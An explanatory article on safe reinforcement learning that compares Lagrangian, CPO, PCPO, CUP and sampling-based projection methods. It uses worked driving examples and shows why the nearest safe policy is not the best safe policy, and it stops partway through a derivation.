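# Projection and Policy Extraction in Constrained Policy Optimisation

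## What does it mean to optimise a policy under a safety constraint?

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Safe reinforcement learning adds a limit on harm, which the system must respect even when breaking it would earn more reward. In many practical tasks the two requirements conflict. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, opens with the example of a self-driving car that may earn more reward at high speed but is then more likely to collide. Methods for resolving this conflict differ in how much reward they give up.

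### The constrained problem

Take a car that should travel fast without hitting anything. At each moment it is in a *state*, here its distance $x$ from a stationary obstacle and its speed $v$. It then takes an *action*, such as braking or accelerating by some amount. A *policy*, usually a neural network, gives the probability of each action in each state. Each action brings a reward, say the distance covered, and a *cost*, say 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The *return* of a policy $\pi$ is the discounted sum of rewards that it collects on average, and its expected cost has the same form:

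$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards and costs count for less.

Learning algorithms also need a way to judge single actions. A *critic* is a network that estimates future return or cost from a state, or from a state and an action. The *advantage* of an action is $A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$, where $Q$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and $V$ is the expected return if the policy chooses the action. The cost advantage is defined the same way, with cost in place of return. Hard braking on an empty road has a negative reward advantage. Close to the obstacle it also has a strongly negative cost advantage, meaning that it reduces expected cost.

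The standard formal statement is the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP). As Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, set it out, the task is to solve

$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d,$$

where $d$ is the cost limit. (There can be several costs, each with its own limit.) The policies that meet the limit form the *feasible set*, $\Pi_C=\{\pi: J_C(\pi)\le d\}$, and the solution is the policy in that set with the highest return. If the states and actions are finite in number and the dynamics are known, linear programming finds this policy exactly. For a neural network steering a car or a robot there is no such shortcut, and training has to approach the solution through many small updates.

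### Limits on the average and limits at every step

The limit $d$ in a CMDP applies to the average cost. If a collision has a cost of 1 and $d$ is 0.01, a policy that crashes on one trip in a hundred is feasible, ignoring discounting. The average can also be much lower than the cost of the worst runs. On Car Goal, a simulated driving task, *Saute RL* (2022) reports a mean safety cost of 16.75 for a standard constrained method, but one run in a hundred had a cost of 73 or more.

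A *state-wise constraint* has to hold at every step. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a glass, which it may release only over a stable surface. A low average rate of violations is not enough here, because a single violation breaks the glass.

*Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact relation between the two kinds of limit. If the expected cost at each step never exceeds $\epsilon=(1-\gamma)d$, the discounted total cannot exceed $\epsilon(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)=d$, so a policy that meets the step limit also meets the limit on the total. A policy can, however, meet the limit on the total and break the step limit. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $d=25$, the limit per step is 0.25. A policy that incurs a cost of 1 on each of its first twenty steps and nothing afterwards has a discounted total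 of about 18, which is within the limit of 25, but it breaks the step limit twenty times. The state-wise constraint is therefore stricter. It leaves fewer policies to choose from, so the best return among them cannot be higher and may be lower. The loss can be small. On Car Goal, the Saute method, which includes the remaining safety allowance in the state, brought the cost to zero even at the 99th percentile, with a task score of 2.81 against 2.91 for the constrained method above.

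To satisfy a constraint at every step, a policy must account for future states, because a violation can become unavoidable well before it happens. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car that can brake at no more than 10 m/s². At a speed of $v$ m/s its stopping distance is $v^2/20$ metres, so it can stay safe only if its distance $x$ from the obstacle satisfies $x\ge v^2/20$. It needs 20 metres at 20 m/s and 45 metres at 30 m/s. A car travelling at 30 m/s with 30 metres of clear road has not yet violated the constraint, but it will hit the obstacle even if it brakes as hard as it can.

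The general definition replaces the cost with a function $h(s)$ that is positive when a state violates the constraint and zero or negative otherwise. For the car, $h=-x$. The quantity that matters is the worst future violation under the best policy,

$$V_h^*(s)=\min_\pi\max_{t\ge 0}h(s_t),\qquad s_0=s.$$

The *feasible region* is the set of states where $V_h^*(s)\le 0$, that is, the states from which some policy can avoid every future violation. In the braking example, the safest policy is to brake as hard as possible, which gives $V_h^*=v^2/20-x$. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) applies the same test to single actions. An action is feasible in a state if the worst violation after taking it, under the best behaviour from then on, is at most zero. A car at 30 m/s with 48 metres ahead needs 45 metres to stop, which leaves 3 metres. It can hold its speed for another tenth of a second, after which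 full braking is the only feasible action.

The worst violation is easier to constrain using a learned estimate than a total cost with the limit set to zero. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that non-negative costs can never sum to less than zero, so a policy would need a total of exactly zero, and a learned estimate almost never equals zero exactly. $V_h^*$ can be negative, which leaves room for error. It also identifies the states where a violation is unavoidable. In those states the sensible aim is to make the violation as small as possible. If the doomed car above brakes fully, it hits the obstacle at about 17 m/s instead of 30.

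### Putting a price on cost

The most common way to solve a CMDP is to turn the limit into a penalty. The *Lagrangian* method trains the policy to maximise

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big),$$

where the *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda\ge 0$ is a price per unit of cost. If the price is too low the car speeds and crashes, and if it is too high the car crawls. Nobody knows the right price in advance, so the algorithm learns it alongside the policy. After each round of training it applies the update

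$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\;\lambda_k+\eta\,(J_C(\pi_k)-d)\big),$$

with a step size $\eta$. The price rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under.

But the multiplier reacts late. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, write it as a running sum of all past violations, which makes the delay easy to see. In an invented example, the limit is 25, the step size is 0.1, the multiplier starts at zero, and the costs in successive rounds are 45, 40, 30, 25, 15 and 5. The multiplier after each round is 2, 3.5, 4, 4, 3 and 1. It peaks just as the cost returns to the limit, so it keeps pushing the cost far below the limit. The multiplier comes down only after the car has spent several rounds driving too slowly, and then the cycle starts again. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in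 Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observed this while training a simulated robot, where the multiplier ran a quarter of a cycle behind the cost.

Their remedy, borrowed from control engineering, adds terms to the Lagrange multiplier that respond to the size of the current violation and how fast it is changing. This damped the swings in their experiments, but *Saute RL* found no significant difference from the plain Lagrangian method on its tasks, even after much tuning. Six years later, Zhang and colleagues still treat overshoot and oscillation as the main weakness of Lagrangian training. They report that their own controller cuts the rate of violations by up to 74%.

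When the limit is zero, the Lagrange multiplier can never fall, because cost is never negative. *ReLOAD* (2023) notes that such extreme limits seldom produce oscillation in practice, but that the task reward has less and less influence on training. State-wise constraints require a separate multiplier for each state, usually from a second network, and according to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such a network makes the oscillation worse. It can spread high multipliers from hazards to nearby safe states, so that the policy avoids those states unnecessarily, and it can lose the high multipliers of states that are still dangerous.

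### Three routes to a safe policy

*Direct constrained optimisation* handles reward and cost in a single problem. The Lagrangian method does this by subtracting a weighted cost from the reward. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, searches at each update for the policy with the best estimated reward among nearby policies that also meet the estimated cost limit. These nearby policies form the *trust region*, the set of policies whose average *KL divergence* from the current one stays below a chosen threshold. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if they agree and grows as the new distribution favours actions that were unlikely under the old one. If the old policy brakes with probability 0.5 in some state, a change to 0.6 gives a divergence of about 0.02, and a change to 0.99 gives about 0.64. Each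 update stays inside the trust region because the advantage estimates come from data that the current policy gathered and become unreliable for a policy that behaves very differently.

*Optimising and then projecting* handles reward and safety in separate steps. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) first updates the policy for reward alone and then, ignoring reward, replaces the result with the closest policy that meets the cost limit. For the car, the first step makes the policy faster without considering collisions, and the second changes it only as much as needed to bring the estimated collision cost within the limit.

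*Extraction* first trains critics to estimate which states and actions are safe and how much return to expect from them, and only then trains a separate model to represent the best safe policy, as in Zheng and colleagues' FISOR. Much of this work is *offline*, meaning that it learns from a fixed dataset, such as logs of past trips, produced by a *behaviour policy* that is often unknown. The new policy must stay close to what the logs contain, because the critics were trained on nothing else. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual final step, *advantage-weighted regression*, in which the model imitates the logged actions with weights that grow exponentially with their estimated advantage.

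The literature uses "projection" for two operations, and a result about one does not necessarily hold for the other. Projecting a *policy* is a training step that changes the network's behaviour in many states at once to bring the expected total cost within the limit. Projecting an *action* concerns one decision in one state. If a critic or a model of the dynamics marks the policy's proposed action as unsafe, the system carries out the closest safe action instead. A component that does this is called a *safety filter*, and it can leave the underlying policy unchanged. Distance here is typically the squared difference between two actions, rather than the divergence between two policies used in policy projection.

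### Measuring conservatism

Safety usually costs something even when the method is perfect. A car that may not crash will be slower than a car that may, and that difference is the price of the constraint itself. *Conservatism* is a further loss, which the constraint does not require. With $\pi^*$ as the best policy in the feasible set, the measure for a feasible policy $\pi$ is the gap

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi),$$

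in so far as it arises because $\pi$ avoids behaviour that would have been safe. Outside small problems nobody knows $J(\pi^*)$. The practical substitute is the highest return that any method has reached on the same task within the limit, and this can only understate the gap.

A common sign of conservatism is unused cost allowance, $d-J_C(\pi)$. Suppose the fastest policy breaks the limit and the current policy is slower, with allowance to spare. Using the fast policy on a small, randomly chosen share of trips would then raise return while keeping the average cost within the limit, so the current policy cannot be the best feasible one. But if the fastest policy stays below the limit, it is the best policy, and it leaves allowance unused without losing any return. Even when the fastest policy breaks the limit, one cannot tell from the unused allowance how much return is missing, or whether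 caution rather than poor learning is the cause.

Experiments in *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) support this. The paper compared twelve algorithms on simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25. In several of the tasks, a walking robot incurs cost for moving too fast.

| Task | Algorithm | Return | Cost (limit 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | CSPO | 6,497 | 18.0 |
| Ant | C-TRPO | 3,043 | 18.0 |
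| Ant | PCPO | 1,729 | 18.5 |
| Hopper | CSPO | 1,692 | 7.1 |
| Hopper | PPO-Lagrangian | 607 | 22.6 |

On Humanoid, the algorithm with the highest return among those within the cost limit left more than a quarter of its allowance unused. On Ant, the projection method PCPO earned 43% less than the trust-region method C-TRPO at nearly the same cost. On Hopper, higher cost went with lower return. The Lagrangian policy used most of its allowance and earned about a third as much as the policy that used little, though its return varied widely between training runs.

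When the limit is zero violations, cost cannot be used to measure how conservative a safe policy is. In the braking experiments of Yang, Zheng and colleagues, one controller had to keep at least the true stopping distance and another had to keep ten times that distance. The stricter controller slowed down at once, while the other held its speed for a while before braking. Both avoided the obstacle and so had zero cost, but if the car were rewarded for speed, braking early would reduce its return.

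## How does projecting a policy differ from optimising it directly?

CPO and PCPO both start each update by running the current policy and estimating from these runs how small changes in the network's weights would affect return and expected cost. CPO takes the cost limit into account while choosing the change, whereas PCPO does so only afterwards.

### The CPO update

The return of a new policy depends on the states it will visit, and nobody knows these before it runs. An exact identity shows where the difficulty lies:

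$$J(\pi')-J(\pi_k)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big].$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the current policy, $\pi'$ the new one, and $\rho_{\pi'}$ the distribution of states that the new policy visits. Achiam and colleagues replace $\rho_{\pi'}$ with $\rho_{\pi_k}$, the distribution of states in the data already gathered, when estimating both return and cost. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which builds on CPO's update, notes that the resulting approximation matches the true return in value and gradient at $\pi_k$. The match worsens as $\pi'$ moves away from $\pi_k$, so CPO limits each update to a trust region around $\pi_k$.

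For a network with thousands of weights even the substitute problem is too expensive to solve exactly, so CPO simplifies it once more. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the weights, $g$ the gradient of the estimated return, $a$ the gradient of the estimated cost, and $b=J_C(\pi_k)-d$ the amount by which the current policy exceeds the limit (negative if it has allowance to spare). The matrix $H$, known as the Fisher information matrix, describes how fast the KL divergence grows as the weights change. The update solves

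$$\max_\Delta\; g^\top\Delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad a^\top\Delta+b\le 0,\qquad \tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta\le\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the trust region. Return and cost are now linear and the trust region is an ellipsoid, so the solution has a simple form:

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{\lambda}H^{-1}(g-\nu a).$$

Here $\nu$ is the Lagrange multiplier for the cost limit, and $\lambda$ sets the length of the step. With a single cost limit, both have explicit formulas. Write $q=g^\top H^{-1}g$, $r=g^\top H^{-1}a$ and $s=a^\top H^{-1}a$. If the step reaches both the cost limit and the edge of the trust region, then

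$$\lambda=\sqrt{\frac{q-r^2/s}{2\delta-b^2/s}},\qquad \nu=\frac{r+\lambda b}{s}.$$

CPO computes the multiplier from scratch at every update, so it does not lag behind the cost as it does in the Lagrangian method. Nobody has to guess the multiplier either, which matters because a fixed penalty weight can be very hard to choose. On a task where a simulated four-legged robot runs in a circle, Achiam and colleagues found that a penalty weight of 1 produced a policy with very high costs, while a weight of 5 produced one that never learned to earn any reward.

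Because the linear estimates are imperfect, CPO finishes with a line search that shortens the step until the original, non-linearised estimates from the sampled data also satisfy the constraints.

Sometimes the problem has no solution. If $b>0$ and $b^2/s>2\delta$, the policy is so far over the limit that no step inside the trust region can bring it back. CPO then takes a recovery step,

$$\Delta=-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{a^\top H^{-1}a}}\;H^{-1}a,$$

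which is a full-length step in the direction that lowers cost fastest. The reward gradient $g$ does not appear in the formula, so the step takes no account of how much return it gives up.

### The PCPO update

PCPO, the algorithm of Yang and colleagues, begins with a reward step that leaves out the cost constraint:

$$\Delta_{1/2}=\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^\top H^{-1}g}}\;H^{-1}g.$$

This is the update of trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a standard algorithm for problems without constraints. It goes to the edge of the trust region in the direction that raises estimated return most. PCPO then looks for the closest set of weights that meets the linearised cost limit,

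$$\min_\Delta\;\tfrac12(\Delta-\Delta_{1/2})^\top L\,(\Delta-\Delta_{1/2})\quad\text{subject to}\quad a^\top\Delta+b\le0.$$

The matrix $L$ defines what "closest" means. With $L=I$, the identity matrix, it is ordinary straight-line distance between weights (the *L2 projection*). With $L=H$ it is approximately the KL divergence between the two policies (the *KL projection*). Both versions have a closed-form solution:

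$$\Delta=\Delta_{1/2}-\max\!\Big(0,\;\frac{a^\top\Delta_{1/2}+b}{a^\top L^{-1}a}\Big)L^{-1}a.$$

The numerator is the estimated violation after the reward step. If it is negative, the maximum is zero and PCPO keeps the reward step unchanged. Otherwise, PCPO moves the policy back along $L^{-1}a$ just far enough to bring the estimated cost to the limit.

### One update by hand

Suppose a driving policy has only two weights. Raising the first makes the car faster, and raising the second makes it brake later. Both changes increase the collision cost, but only the first increases the return, so $g=(1,0)$ and $a=(1,1)$. Let $H=I$, let the policy be at its cost limit ($b=0$), and let the trust region be a circle of radius 1, so $\delta=\tfrac12$.

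PCPO's reward step goes to $(1,0)$, where the estimated cost is 1 over the limit. Since $a^\top a=2$, the projection subtracts $\tfrac12(1,1)$, and the update ends at $(0.5,-0.5)$ with an estimated return gain of 0.5. For CPO, the formulas above give $\nu=0.5$ and $\lambda\approx0.707$, so the update ends at about $(0.707,-0.707)$ with an estimated gain of about 0.707.

Both algorithms make the car faster and have it brake earlier to compensate. They change the policy in the same direction, but PCPO takes a shorter step. Its reward step uses the whole trust region to increase speed, and the projection then undoes half of that increase, so the final policy lies well inside the trust region.

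The more strongly reward and cost conflict, the shorter PCPO's step is relative to CPO's. For a policy at its limit, with the KL projection, the formulas give a PCPO step that is $\sin\varphi$ times as long as CPO's, where $\varphi$ is the angle between $g$ and $a$ as measured by $H^{-1}$. In the example the angle is 45° and PCPO obtains 71% of CPO's gain. At 10°, where almost everything that raises return also raises cost, it would obtain 17%. A larger $\delta$ in the reward step could make up the difference (doubling it gives exactly CPO's step in the example), but the right factor depends on the angle, which changes from one update to the next. Later updates can also recover the lost gain, since each continues from where the last one ended. This comparison does not cover where repeated projection finally settles.

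If the policy's cost starts above or below its limit, the two steps no longer point in the same direction. The table uses the same gradients and varies only the starting cost.

| Starting cost | PCPO step | PCPO gain | CPO step | CPO gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 below the limit | (0.75, −0.25) | 0.75 | (0.91, −0.41) | 0.91 |
| At the limit | (0.50, −0.50) | 0.50 | (0.71, −0.71) | 0.71 |
| 0.5 above the limit | (0.25, −0.75) | 0.25 | (0.41, −0.91) | 0.41 |
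| 2 above the limit | (−0.50, −1.50) | −0.50 | (−0.71, −0.71) | −0.71 |

In the first three rows, both updates end exactly at the estimated limit, and CPO gains more each time. CPO's problem remains solvable when the current policy violates the constraint slightly, as the third row shows and Achiam and colleagues point out. CPO can then restore safety and raise return in the same update. The PCPO paper incorrectly describes the problem as infeasible whenever the current policy violates the constraint.

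In the last row, however, the policy is too far over the limit for any step of length 1 to bring it back within the limit, so CPO takes its recovery step. That step lowers the return by 0.71 and still leaves the cost 0.59 above the limit. PCPO reaches the limit in one update and lowers the return by only 0.5, but its step has length 1.58, well outside the trust region, where the linear estimates of return and cost are less reliable.

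### What the guarantees cover

Theorem 3.1 in the PCPO paper bounds the damage that one update can do. If the current policy is feasible and PCPO uses the KL projection, then

$$J(\pi_{k+1})-J(\pi_k)\ge-\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_R}{(1-\gamma)^2},\qquad J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

$\epsilon_R$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the reward advantage averaged over the new policy's actions in each state. $\epsilon_C$ is the same quantity for cost. Achiam and colleagues had already proved bounds of this form for CPO. The bounds carry over to PCPO because a feasible current policy belongs to the set onto which PCPO projects, and projection onto a convex set never moves a point farther from any member of that set. The reward step stays inside the trust region, so the projected policy does too. The proof assumes that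 the feasible set is convex. The linearised constraint always gives a convex set, but the true constraint may not.

The bounds are very loose. Achiam and colleagues trained with $\gamma=0.995$ and $\delta=0.01$, which makes the factor in front of $\epsilon_C$ about 5,600. If each unsafe step costs 1, the discounted total can never exceed 200. With a limit of 10, the bound is higher than this maximum, and so gives no information, once $\epsilon_C$ is above roughly 0.034. In practice, the theorem is useful for showing that smaller steps carry less risk. To add a safety margin beyond the theoretical guarantee, Achiam and colleagues trained a second network to predict the chance of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, and added that chance to the cost. This removed almost all of the remaining violations, although CPO came close to the limit without it.

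For a policy that starts over its limit, Theorem 3.2 gives the same two bounds with $\delta$ replaced by

$$\delta+\frac{b^2}{2\,a^\top H^{-1}a}.$$

The extra term accounts for the possibility that the projection leaves the trust region. In the last row of the table, it raises $\delta$ from 0.5 to 1.5, which makes the worst case about 1.7 times as bad. PCPO can therefore recover quickly, but its guarantee about the resulting policy weakens the farther the projection has to move it.

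### What projection buys

PCPO's main attraction is that one formula covers every case, so it doesn't need to test whether the problem has a solution or use a separate recovery rule. Like CPO, it also has no penalty weight to tune, whereas Lagrangian and fixed-penalty methods do.

Recovery matters most when the limit is hard to meet. Yang and colleagues ran CPO and PCPO on tasks with a smaller safe area and a cost limit of zero. CPO needed more recovery steps on these tasks, and only PCPO with the KL projection both satisfied the constraint and earned the highest reward. The comparison is less clear across wider benchmarks.

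PCPO also has no line search, though this depends partly on taking small steps. When Yang and colleagues removed the line search from CPO at $\delta=0.01$, CPO's reward varied more between runs, but it learned to satisfy the constraint slightly faster. They expected the effect to be minor with a smaller $\delta$, and their main experiments used 0.0001 for every algorithm. Step length grows with the square root of $\delta$, so these steps were a tenth as long as those in the original CPO experiments. The linear estimate of the cost stays accurate over short steps, which leaves fewer errors for a line search to correct.

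Noise in the estimates is a further concern, because a projection that goes all the way back to the limit depends on accurate measurements of the violation and its gradient. Belouadah and colleagues also start from the shortest step to the linearised safety boundary, but they aim to remove only a fraction of the violation at each update, because a full correction can be too aggressive when the gradients are noisy. In the one test relevant to this concern, PCPO used only 500 samples per update, 1% of the usual number. Its reward and cost both fluctuated more, but it still did better than CPO on both.

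### Choosing the distance

The two projections coincide when $H=I$. Real networks are far from this case because some weights affect behaviour much more than others. If the policy in the example is instead more sensitive to the second weight, so that $H$ has 1 and 4 on its diagonal, the reward step still goes to $(1,0)$. The L2 projection again returns $(0.5,-0.5)$, but the divergence from the current policy is now 0.625, above the limit of 0.5. The KL projection returns $(0.2,-0.2)$, with a divergence of 0.1. CPO would go to about $(0.45,-0.45)$.

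The L2 projection gains the most here, but only by leaving the trust region, even though the policy started feasible. This is why the theorems cover only the KL projection. With other gradients, the L2 correction can lose more return than the reward step gained. The KL projection cannot do this from a feasible policy, at least while the linear estimates hold, because it measures distance the same way as the reward step.

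In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, reward tended to improve more steadily with the KL projection and fluctuate more with the L2 projection, but the L2 projection often did better on cost, particularly in larger tasks. The KL projection needs $H^{-1}a$, and inverting $H$ is impractical for a large network, so PCPO approximates $H^{-1}a$ iteratively with the conjugate gradient method. If $H$ is badly conditioned, meaning that the policy is far more sensitive to some changes in the weights than to others, a few iterations give a poor approximation and the correction points the wrong way.

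On a traffic-light control task, PCPO with the KL projection violated the constraint more than TRPO, which ignores the constraint. Raising the number of iterations from 10 to 20 reduced both the numerical error and the violations. In a case like this, it is worth checking how accurately the software computed the projection before concluding that the projection itself is at fault.

### CUP: projection by gradient descent

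*Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2022) introduces CUP, an algorithm designed to avoid both the linear approximations and the calculations with $H$, which take a lot of computation for large networks. CUP keeps PCPO's two steps but carries out each by ordinary gradient descent.

For the reward step, CUP uses a technique from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm for unconstrained problems. The objective depends on the ratio of each sampled action's new probability to its old one, and there is no further gain from improving an action's probability once this ratio leaves a narrow band around 1. If the band extends from 0.8 to 1.2, raising a good action's probability by more than 20% brings no further benefit. This keeps the new policy near the old one without an explicit trust region.

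For the projection, CUP minimises

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{k+1/2},\pi)+\nu\big(\hat C(\pi)-d\big),$$

where $\pi_{k+1/2}$ is the policy after the reward step. The estimated cost $\hat C(\pi)$ includes a margin, $\beta\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_k,\pi)}$, which grows as the policy moves away from the one that gathered the data. CUP learns the multiplier $\nu$ with the update rule of the Lagrangian method.

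Using a multiplier brings back some of what PCPO had removed. The multiplier $\nu$ now weighs cost against distance from the improved policy rather than against return, but users must still choose its step size. Until $\nu$ settles, the result is only roughly the nearest safe policy. In the experiments, $\nu$ stayed flat while the estimated cost was below the limit and rose once the cost exceeded it, as intended.

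CUP's worst-case bounds cover generalised advantage estimation, which the CPO analysis had left out. This standard technique reduces noise by blending estimates over short and long horizons. But when the blend includes estimates more than one step ahead, the bound includes the number of possible states as a factor. A robot with continuously varying joint angles has infinitely many states, so the bound gives no information for the tasks CUP was designed for.

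Yang and colleagues also describe FOCOPS (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020), which uses "projection" in another sense. It first solves CPO's constrained problem over all possible policies, including ones that no network of the given size could represent. The solution multiplies the current probability of each action by an exponential factor, which is larger for actions with a high reward advantage and smaller for those with a high cost advantage. The projection step then trains the network to match this target as closely as possible. FOCOPS balances reward against cost before projecting, so its target avoids PCPO's shortened step, although the network may fail to match it.

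### Projecting onto a safe set measured from trials

All the methods so far need a gradient of the cost. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (Cao, Borrelli and Joa, 2025) addresses the case where engineers can test whether a policy is safe by running it, but cannot compute how safety depends on the weights. Its method, SCPO, starts from a simple backup controller already known to be safe. A neural network adds a correction to the controller's output. This correction is initially zero, so the first policy is exactly the backup.

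Training then proposes an ordinary gradient update $\Delta_{\text{raw}}$ for the task. Let $h_i(\theta)$ be the safety measures for a policy with weights $\theta$, each at most zero when the policy is safe. SCPO looks for the nearest update that satisfies

$$h_i(\theta)+\nabla h_i(\theta)^\top\Delta+\frac{\ell_i}{2}\|\Delta\|^2\le0\quad\text{for every }i.$$

The constant $\ell_i$ limits how sharply the safety measure can curve, so the last term is a margin for error. Since the gradient $\nabla h_i$ is unknown, SCPO stores recent updates and the safety measured after each, and searches only among combinations of these updates. The size of this search depends on the number of stored updates and safety measures, not on the number of weights in the network.

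A case with a single stored update shows how the method works. Suppose the safety measure is −1 now and +1 after the full raw update, which is therefore unsafe. A straight line between the two values reaches zero halfway, so without a margin SCPO would take half of the update. Now let $\ell\|\Delta_{\text{raw}}\|^2=1$. For a fraction $\xi$ of the update, the condition becomes

$$-1+2\xi+\tfrac12(\xi^2+\xi)\le0.$$

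The term in $\xi^2$ allows for curvature along the new step, and the added $\tfrac12\xi$ allows for error in a slope estimated from one measurement. The largest permitted fraction is 0.37. SCPO runs the resulting policy to check it. If the policy fails, SCPO increases $\ell$ and solves the problem again.

When the current policy is safe, SCPO is always allowed to leave it unchanged, so if the first policy is safe, every later one it accepts is also safe. This guarantee is stronger than CPO's or PCPO's because it applies to individual runs and allows no violation on them. However, it covers only the situations tested, and Cao and colleagues test a selected set of critical scenarios rather than every possible situation. The method also has to run the raw updates to measure them, and these may be unsafe, so most applications would need a simulator for that step.

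In the first of the paper's two small experiments, a network learned a wavy curve, the sum of three sine functions, with its output required to stay between −1.4 and 1.4. The curve goes outside this range in places. With projection, the network followed the curve where it could and flattened out at the boundary, with no violations. A network trained with a penalty did violate the limits, even though the penalty method had access to gradients that SCPO did not use.

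The second experiment used a point mass pushed by a limited force, and the network had to imitate a deliberately bad expert. The expert's control was aggressive and erratic, and it failed to bring the mass to rest from many starting positions. The learned policy moved towards the expert's behaviour but still reached the target from the states where the backup controller could.

Neither experiment compares SCPO with CPO or PCPO, and both measure success by how well the network imitates a target rather than by reward. They show that the projection can reject harmful updates, but not how much it would reduce return on a task like those above. Cao and colleagues call the method conservative. The projection can only shrink and recombine updates already proposed during training, so if all of these lead towards the boundary, it cannot find a safe direction that would still improve the policy.

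## Why is the nearest safe policy not the best safe policy?

Projection gives the safe policy closest to the starting policy, while the solution to the constrained problem is the safe policy with the highest return. These are usually different policies. The loss in return depends on how distance is measured and on whether projection happens once after training or after every small update.

### Projecting once, after training

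Suppose a driving policy has two settings, its speed on side roads, $x$, and its speed on the motorway, $y$, in arbitrary units. The ideal value of each is 2. The car does most of its driving on the motorway, so an error there costs nine times as much:

$$J(x,y)=-(x-2)^2-9(y-2)^2.$$

The expected collision cost is $x+y$, where $x$ and $y$ are the two speeds, and the limit is 2. Training without the limit leads to $(2,2)$, where the return is 0 and the cost is 4. The nearest point within the limit is $(1,1)$, where the return is $-1-9=-10$.

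The best safe policy is a different point on the line $x+y=2$. There, moving a little speed from one road to the other cannot raise the return, so the two slopes must be equal, and $2(2-x)=18(2-y)$. This gives $(0.2,1.8)$, with a return of $-3.24-0.36=-3.6$. The car drives very slowly on side roads and keeps most of its speed on the motorway. The projection instead cuts both speeds by the same amount, because straight-line distance weights them equally.

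Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, make this argument for single actions. Projection loses nothing when the unconstrained action is already safe, but when it is unsafe, the nearest safe action may not be the most valuable one. They prove that choosing the action with the highest critic value inside the safe set is optimal, provided the critic is accurate there. They do not estimate the loss from projecting, which depends on the problem.

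For a quadratic return and one linear limit, it is easy to work out how bad the loss can get. Let $\kappa$ be the ratio of the largest curvature of the return to the smallest, here 9. By a standard result called the Kantorovich inequality, the return that projection gives up relative to the unconstrained optimum is at most

$$\frac{(1+\kappa)^2}{4\kappa}$$

times what the best safe policy gives up. For $\kappa=9$ the factor is 2.78, and the example reaches it, since $10/3.6=2.78$. If motorway errors cost 99 times as much as side-road errors, projection still gives $(1,1)$, now with a return of −100, while the best safe policy earns −3.96. The direction of the limit matters too. If the only limit were $y\le1$, the nearest safe point and the best one would both be $(2,1)$, because the limit would not force a trade between the two speeds.

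The loss disappears if the distance weights each squared difference in proportion to the curvature of the return. The projection then minimises $(x-2)^2+9(y-2)^2$ over the safe set, which is the same as maximising $J$, and moves $(2,2)$ to $(0.2,1.8)$ in one step. Lin and Xu (2026), in *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters*, prove the corresponding result for actions whose value is exactly quadratic. This method requires knowing the curvature of the return.

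KL divergence measures how much behaviour changes, not how much return is lost, so projecting with it does not solve the problem. Suppose the matrix $H$, which approximates KL divergence near the current policy, is diagonal with entries 1 and 4. A single KL projection from $(2,2)$ reaches $(0.4,1.6)$, with a return of −4.0. If the entries are 4 and 1, it reaches $(1.6,0.4)$, with a return of −23.2, which is worse than the straight-line projection. KL divergence is exactly the right distance only in special cases, such as when the return includes a suitable KL penalty.

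### Projecting after every small step

PCPO is modelled on projected gradient ascent, which takes a small step along the gradient, projects, and then recomputes the gradient. Starting from $(1,1)$ with a step size of 0.05, the gradient is $(2,18)$, so the step goes to $(1.1,1.9)$ and the projection returns the policy to $(0.6,1.4)$. The next two updates end at $(0.4,1.6)$ and $(0.3,1.7)$. The return rises from −10 to −5.2, then to −4.0 and −3.7, and each update halves the distance to the best safe policy.

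Repetition helps because the gradient brings the return into the projection. For a current policy $\theta$, a gradient $g$ and a step size $\eta$, the projection minimises $\|\theta'-\theta-\eta g\|^2$ over safe policies $\theta'$. Expanding the square shows that this is the same as maximising

$$g^\top(\theta'-\theta)-\frac{1}{2\eta}\|\theta'-\theta\|^2.$$

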